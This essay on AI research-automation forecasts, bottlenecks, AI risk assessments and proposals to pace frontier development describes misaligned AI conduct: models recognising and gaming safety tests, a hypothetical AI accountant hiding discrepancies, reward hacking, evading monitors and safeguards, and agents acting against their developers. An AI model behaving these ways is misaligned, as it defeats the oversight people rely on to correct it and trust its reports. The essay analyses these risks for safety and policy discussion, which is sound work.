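The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its dates forward within a week of METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when there would be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

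One of their methods in August needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, so the gain over working without AI was 1. He expected the gain to double every five months, and he thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times, or a gain of 19. The time required is

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value. A METR study had found speeds of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the date by a year, to May 2029. Anthropic's staff survey gave a figure of 4, which brings the date forward to September 2027.

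The November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covers a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one when it would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it even odds of happening before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

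They used six methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports for its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed each point on Epoch's index brings | July or December 2027 |
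| A simple model by Tom Davidson of software improving itself | During 2027 |
| The group's full simulation, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among these six forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Several use Anthropic's reports about itself or METR's report about Anthropic, so an error in those reports would shift several forecasts together. Davidson's model assumes that software can keep improving itself without much more computing power, which is one of the main points in dispute. Three of the simple extrapolations, however, leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if one occurs.

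The simulation's result needs particular caution. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their simulation had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that by November. They kept the few runs that did reach it and looked at what happened next. But such a large surprise may mean the simulation is wrong, in which case its unusual runs aren't a reliable guide to 2027 either. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

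They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. A company now seems more likely to automate AI research in 2027 than it did in August. But the forecasts don't establish an exact date, and they rely too heavily on one company's redacted data for us to treat 2027 as settled.

### Where research could get stuck

Schulman's point in the September debate hosted by Patel, that people get held up wherever a model has weak judgement or can't check itself, applies to AI research too. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a computer will run when only part of its work speeds up, shows how much difference this can make. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

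1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 90% of a research project 100 times faster, and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 0.9 days of AI work and ten days of human work, so the whole project goes only about nine times faster.

| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
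| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Thomas Kwa applied similar reasoning to coding at Anthropic. Kwa writes that if everything besides coding is a strict bottleneck, a company will produce only a limited amount of code, however fast its models write. If other work took half the researchers' time before AI, for example, total output can at most double.

Under Amdahl's law, progress can look modest for a long time and then accelerate sharply as models' judgement improves. In the lower rows of the table, the speed-up jumps from nine times to 50 times when models take over most of the last 10%. This makes the law an unreliable reason to expect slow progress, though it is often quoted as one. If Cotra's figure of ten times the labour is right, people's own slow work can account for no more than a tenth of what research used to require.

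Scarce computing power could still hold research back after AI had taken over all the human work. A company with 100 times the labour may have to wait for the same number of chips to finish its experiments. By Cotra's formula, the extra labour would make research only ten times faster, and if experiments were a strict bottleneck, it would make no difference. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's finding rules out a strict bottleneck, because progress roughly doubled although computing power grew no faster than before. He still considers it plausible that chips will become the main limit a little later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them without more computing power for training.

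Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the AI company Baseten, suggested a deeper limit in Patel's debate. He asked how far today's combination of transformers (the standard design for language models) and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He compared AI to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which looks smooth on a graph but required engineers to keep inventing new techniques. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the debate, gives the argument's conclusion that AI may need a new kind of technique to get much smarter, and that today's models may be unable to invent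 it.

O'Neill also distinguished research that improves a known measure from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal beforehand. His example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind had been trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, chose to train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. O'Neill thinks this change came from human intuition, because no existing measure pointed to it.

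His argument depends on the current approach stalling before AI can find a replacement. Models that only improve results on known measures might still advance that approach a great deal, and human researchers could supply the occasional change of direction. All the participants in the debate also found it credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years. If Cotra is right, this may already have happened at Anthropic. Schulman expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based cognitive work in three to four years.

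Davidson's conclusion lies between O'Neill's doubts and the AI Futures Project's forecasts. He thinks METR's report clearly points to earlier automation of AI research. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, and he calls the evidence for it far from overwhelming. Even without such a feedback loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. If that began in early 2028, research that would ordinarily take four years would take 16 months to two years, and lasting learning would arrive between mid-2029 and early 2030. That is later than Kokotajlo said but well before Patel's 2032.

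### Which problems would automated research solve?

Automated research is likely to help reasoning most, at least where a program can check the answers. An AI system doing this research can propose a change to the training method, train a small model and see within hours whether the model solves more problems.

Automated research should help with continual learning too. Researchers need few resources to measure whether a model forgets old skills when it learns new ones, so an automated researcher could try thousands of remedies. But long trials in real jobs would take as long as before, so automated research could bring forward the solutions to the two problems by different amounts.

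AI already helps interpretability researchers describe a model's features. But some interpretability methods find plausible patterns even in untrained networks, so automation could speed up the production of false explanations as well as true ones. Automation would be more dependable on narrow tasks with known answers, such as finding a flaw that another team has planted.

Alignment is harder to hand over because a failed attempt at it can look successful. A bad idea for improving reasoning makes a model get more answers wrong. After a failed attempt to improve honesty, though, a model may still pass every honesty test because it recognises the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does.

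Suppose an automated researcher proposes 1,000 methods to stop the AI accountant from hiding discrepancies, and ten of them work. When the company tests them all, those ten pass, but so do 50 others that have only taught the accountant to notice when it's being tested. So only one in six of the methods that pass actually works. If the researcher works ten times as fast, the company gets 100 methods that work and 500 that only appear to, and it still has no better way to tell them apart.

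Better tests would help, but METR found that even recent models are only just adequate at designing them. An automated researcher that has itself learned to produce whatever its grader rates highly might also select methods that score well over methods that work, and the company would have to use the same doubtful tests to detect this.

Schulman thinks the part of the job people will keep longest is deciding what models ought to do. According to 张, Schulman calls this the first part of alignment and says it is why developers need so many people for the later stages of training. An automated researcher can work out how to make the AI accountant report every discrepancy above £5, but a person still has to decide whether the bakery's owner would want to hear about them all.

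AI can automate some alignment research much as it can other research. It can build better monitors, search for inputs that make a model cheat, and reduce cheating on tasks where investigators can establish what happened. But if a company makes this work 100 times faster and people still have to judge whether the results can be trusted, the speed of their judgement will limit progress, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to skip that step.

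## Can AI become dangerous while these problems remain unsolved?

AI could become dangerous years before it becomes general, so an unsolved problem that delays general AI might not delay the danger. A catastrophe might need only one unusually strong ability, together with a person who misuses it or a system that pursues the wrong aim.

### One strong ability may be enough

Unreliability is a bigger problem for an employer than for an attacker. Suppose the AI accountant's monthly work has 100 steps, it gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single error spoils the accounts. Its chance of producing correct accounts is

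0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

which makes it a poor accountant. Now suppose another system is searching for a security weakness. Each attempt fails 99% of the time, but it can make 300 attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The second calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failure does the attacker no harm. Real attackers often set off an alarm after a few tries. But someone searching for mathematical weaknesses in cryptography can work in private, so failure does them very little harm.

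Cryptography protects payments and messages with calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard for an outsider to reverse. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They had planned to move their systems to "post-quantum" standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Cryptographers designed those standards to resist quantum computers, using different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses.

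Anthropic and OpenAI said the encryption flaws their models found were not an immediate threat to the public. The American government's notices were harder to interpret, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both assessments could be right, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them whenever a workable attack appears. A flaw that hardly anyone can exploit today may therefore still endanger secrets that must be kept for decades.

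A model can make a discovery like this without being generally capable. It needs mathematical reasoning, which developers have improved greatly, and a program can often check whether a proposed attack works. Lasting memory is unnecessary because, once the model has found a method, ordinary software can apply it.

The same ability helps defenders, who in this case learned of the weaknesses first. But the companies also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Withholding the methods gives everyone else time to change their systems, but only until another group finds the same weaknesses.

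Many other catastrophes would take more varied work. A system that can't learn on the job would probably fail at a plan that involved obtaining materials, running a laboratory and adapting to setbacks for months. But a person could do those parts and use the system only for what they couldn't do themselves. Missing abilities are therefore better protection against a system acting alone than against someone misusing it.

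Systems have also caused trouble without anyone misusing them. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had at times acted against their developers' intentions, including outside the company's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that the most serious of these incidents did little damage, but that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. In September he feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He presents this as a worry rather than a calculation, and he was arguing for a slowdown. Still, his scenario requires only that agents get better at attacking computers while their alignment stays as it is.

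### Low risk, for now

In August 2026, Anthropic assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe (*Risk Report*, 2026). The company thinks they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour. If one did, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

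In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

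METR describes this review as relatively lightweight. Its staff relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's criticisms are more believable than its agreement, because reviewers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of a company that can veto their work.

Some made-up numbers show why it matters that limited capabilities account for most of the safety. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be severely misaligned, which has a 5% chance, and to be able to do great harm unnoticed, which has a 2% chance. The safeguards must also fail, which has a 50% chance. If these are independent, the risk is

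0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. Now suppose that the next model is much more capable, and its chance of being able to do great harm unnoticed is 80%. The risk becomes

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02

or one in 50. It has risen fortyfold, although the company's alignment training and safeguards are as good as before. In practice it would probably rise further, because a more capable model would also be better at getting past the safeguards.

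Some of the abilities that researchers most want to add would weaken this reassurance. A model that starts every session afresh can pursue a plan for months only by leaving itself notes, which a monitor can read. A model with lasting memory in its weights could do so without such notes. Better judgement would help a model tell when nobody was checking its work. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get bigger, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

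The reassurance also applies only to models that existed last summer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If time horizons still double every four months, they have more than doubled since July.

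### When a model outgrows its safety tests

The computer scientist Yejin Choi has argued that models which keep learning after release can make their safety tests out of date. At present, a developer tests one set of weights, and every customer uses that set. Suppose 10,000 businesses each used an AI accountant that updated its weights every week. After a year, the updates would have produced 520,000 new versions, none of them covered by the developer's original tests.

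An AI accountant that keeps learning on the job could change for the worse without anyone intending it. If the bakery's owner praises tidy books and never looks for hidden discrepancies, the accountant learns that the books only have to look right, as it would from a careless grader. Researchers have already found that training language models on new tasks can weaken their safety training. Interpretability findings could also go out of date. If researchers find the pattern of activations that represents "this is a test" in January, they will have to check whether it still means the same thing in June, after the model's weights have changed.

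Developers could keep new learning in a small, removable set of weights, run a short series of tests after each update and restore the previous version if it fails. But a gradual change might pass the tests every week. If they can't detect a rise of less than 0.1 percentage points in the rate of cheating, 52 weekly updates could raise it by almost 5.2 points before anyone noticed. Comparing each version with the original, as well as with the previous week's, would catch the drift, provided the accountant hadn't learned to recognise the tests.

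Memory files cause a milder version of the same problem, because notes also change what a model does. But people can read and delete a note, which they can't do with a lesson spread across millions of weights. Although notes are a clumsy substitute for lasting learning, they are easier to supervise, so solving continual learning could make alignment and interpretability harder.

### A limit on pretraining

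If systems may become dangerous before anyone can reliably detect misalignment, developers could hold capabilities back until detection improves. Most pacing proposals are meant to achieve this. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data on 22 November, he proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Under such an agreement, unsolved problems in alignment and interpretability would delay development even though engineers could continue without solving them.

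*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's reasoning for the proposal. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as loss (log-perplexity) falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know which abilities will appear and says developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects the main methods of checking alignment to keep getting worse. His argument for a general measure is good because developers can't write tests for abilities they haven't thought of.

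Comparing companies would take some care because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Of two equally good models, Anthropic's would therefore appear to reach a limit first. Measuring loss per word or character would solve this. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.

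Kaplan welcomed the idea on 4 December but saw three drawbacks, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026). First, a limit on loss would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, developers could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Third, companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

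The last of these is the most worrying, because the rule would push developers towards the kind of training that produces reward hacking. Lorica notes in his account of the reply that developers could also spend the time finding better training methods.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same pretraining loss, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open models as a group. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies would probably move staff and chips from pretraining to later training. Halving the speed would still double the time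 for safety work before models gained a given ability.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful addition because it directly affects whether people could catch a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly overlaps with this list. It proposes publishing figures on how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

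### Progress that waits behind the limit

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They judged it "good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

They agree that loss can be manipulated. In their example, a very capable model never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite when such a token comes next, because −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would notice that immediately, but there are probably subtler tricks. Companies may also have honest reasons to change their tokenizer or to train on something other than next-token prediction, which could make it unclear what counts as cheating.

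Larsen and colleagues also worry about what they call overhang, which is progress that builds up unused. Suppose companies keep finding methods that double training efficiency every six months while a limit lasts 18 months. When it ends, they can train a model eight times as efficiently, and capabilities may jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the methods while the limit lasts. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, although other kinds of pacing have a similar weakness.

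| What a rule holds back | What can build up meanwhile |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Better training methods |
| Computing power for capabilities research | Chips that a company can switch back to that research |
| The release of finished models | Private models much stronger than the public ones |

They conclude that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good. Lifting the limit gradually would also make the burst smaller. A harder problem for them is that later training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. So they see a limit on loss as one part of a larger arrangement, in which an outside body decides whether companies have kept to it, though Pachocki didn't name one.

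### Amodei's plan

Amodei proposed such an arrangement in September. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. The plan is meant to give companies time to align each model, and outsiders time to confirm that they have done so, without requiring companies to stop training.

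By November, Amodei (2026) wanted a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the AI industry regulate itself, and especially why the company winning the race should decide how fast it goes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a rule that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader. Such a rule could still be a good one, but the leader's interest in it is a reason for a government to set the limits and choose the evaluators, since a company can stop inviting evaluators whenever it likes.

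### The case against waiting

If a company waits, a competitor may take the lead and may be less careful. Amodei makes the same argument about countries. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Common limits are meant to solve this problem by having all companies slow down together, with evaluators confirming it, so that none loses ground. That could work among a few American companies under one law. It is much harder between the United States and China, which have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents but have not agreed on any limits. Amodei proposes restricting exports of advanced chips, which helps preserve the American lead, and using some of that lead to slow down. A country that is 12 months ahead can spend six months on safety and still be first. This assumes that it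 knows how far ahead it is and that nobody steals its methods. Winning the race also wouldn't protect a country from its own misaligned systems.

Critics also object that nobody has defined the milestones. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that we don't know how to get strong evidence that it's safe to resume, even if it is, and probably won't find out soon. A limit tied to a vague milestone could last forever, but more likely, companies under commercial pressure would announce that they had reached the milestone.

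Developers could begin with a milestone that covers only part of the problem, such as requiring a monitor to catch 300 planted acts of sabotage in a row, hidden in jobs of realistic length. Passing would give 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such acts, though only of the kinds that somebody thought to plant. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about where to set the first limit, because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are all clearly inadequate. Davidmanheim goes further and would stop all training until there are agreed rules. These arguments support starting a slowdown but don't establish when it would be safe to end it.

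Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense for this reason. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so testing their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and deceive, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

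The objection still applies, because some faults may appear only in stronger models. For example, reasoning that models don't write down became a serious concern only recently. A series of limits deals with this better than one permanent limit, since researchers can study each generation before developers train the next. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting only the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, which would leave the rest free for safety research. Companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless research than leave real capabilities work unrestricted. Training a stronger model to study its faults would probably count against the limit. Safety researchers could manage without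 stronger models for now, because they still can't reliably tell a model that behaves well from one that has recognised the test, and they can work on that problem with the models they have.
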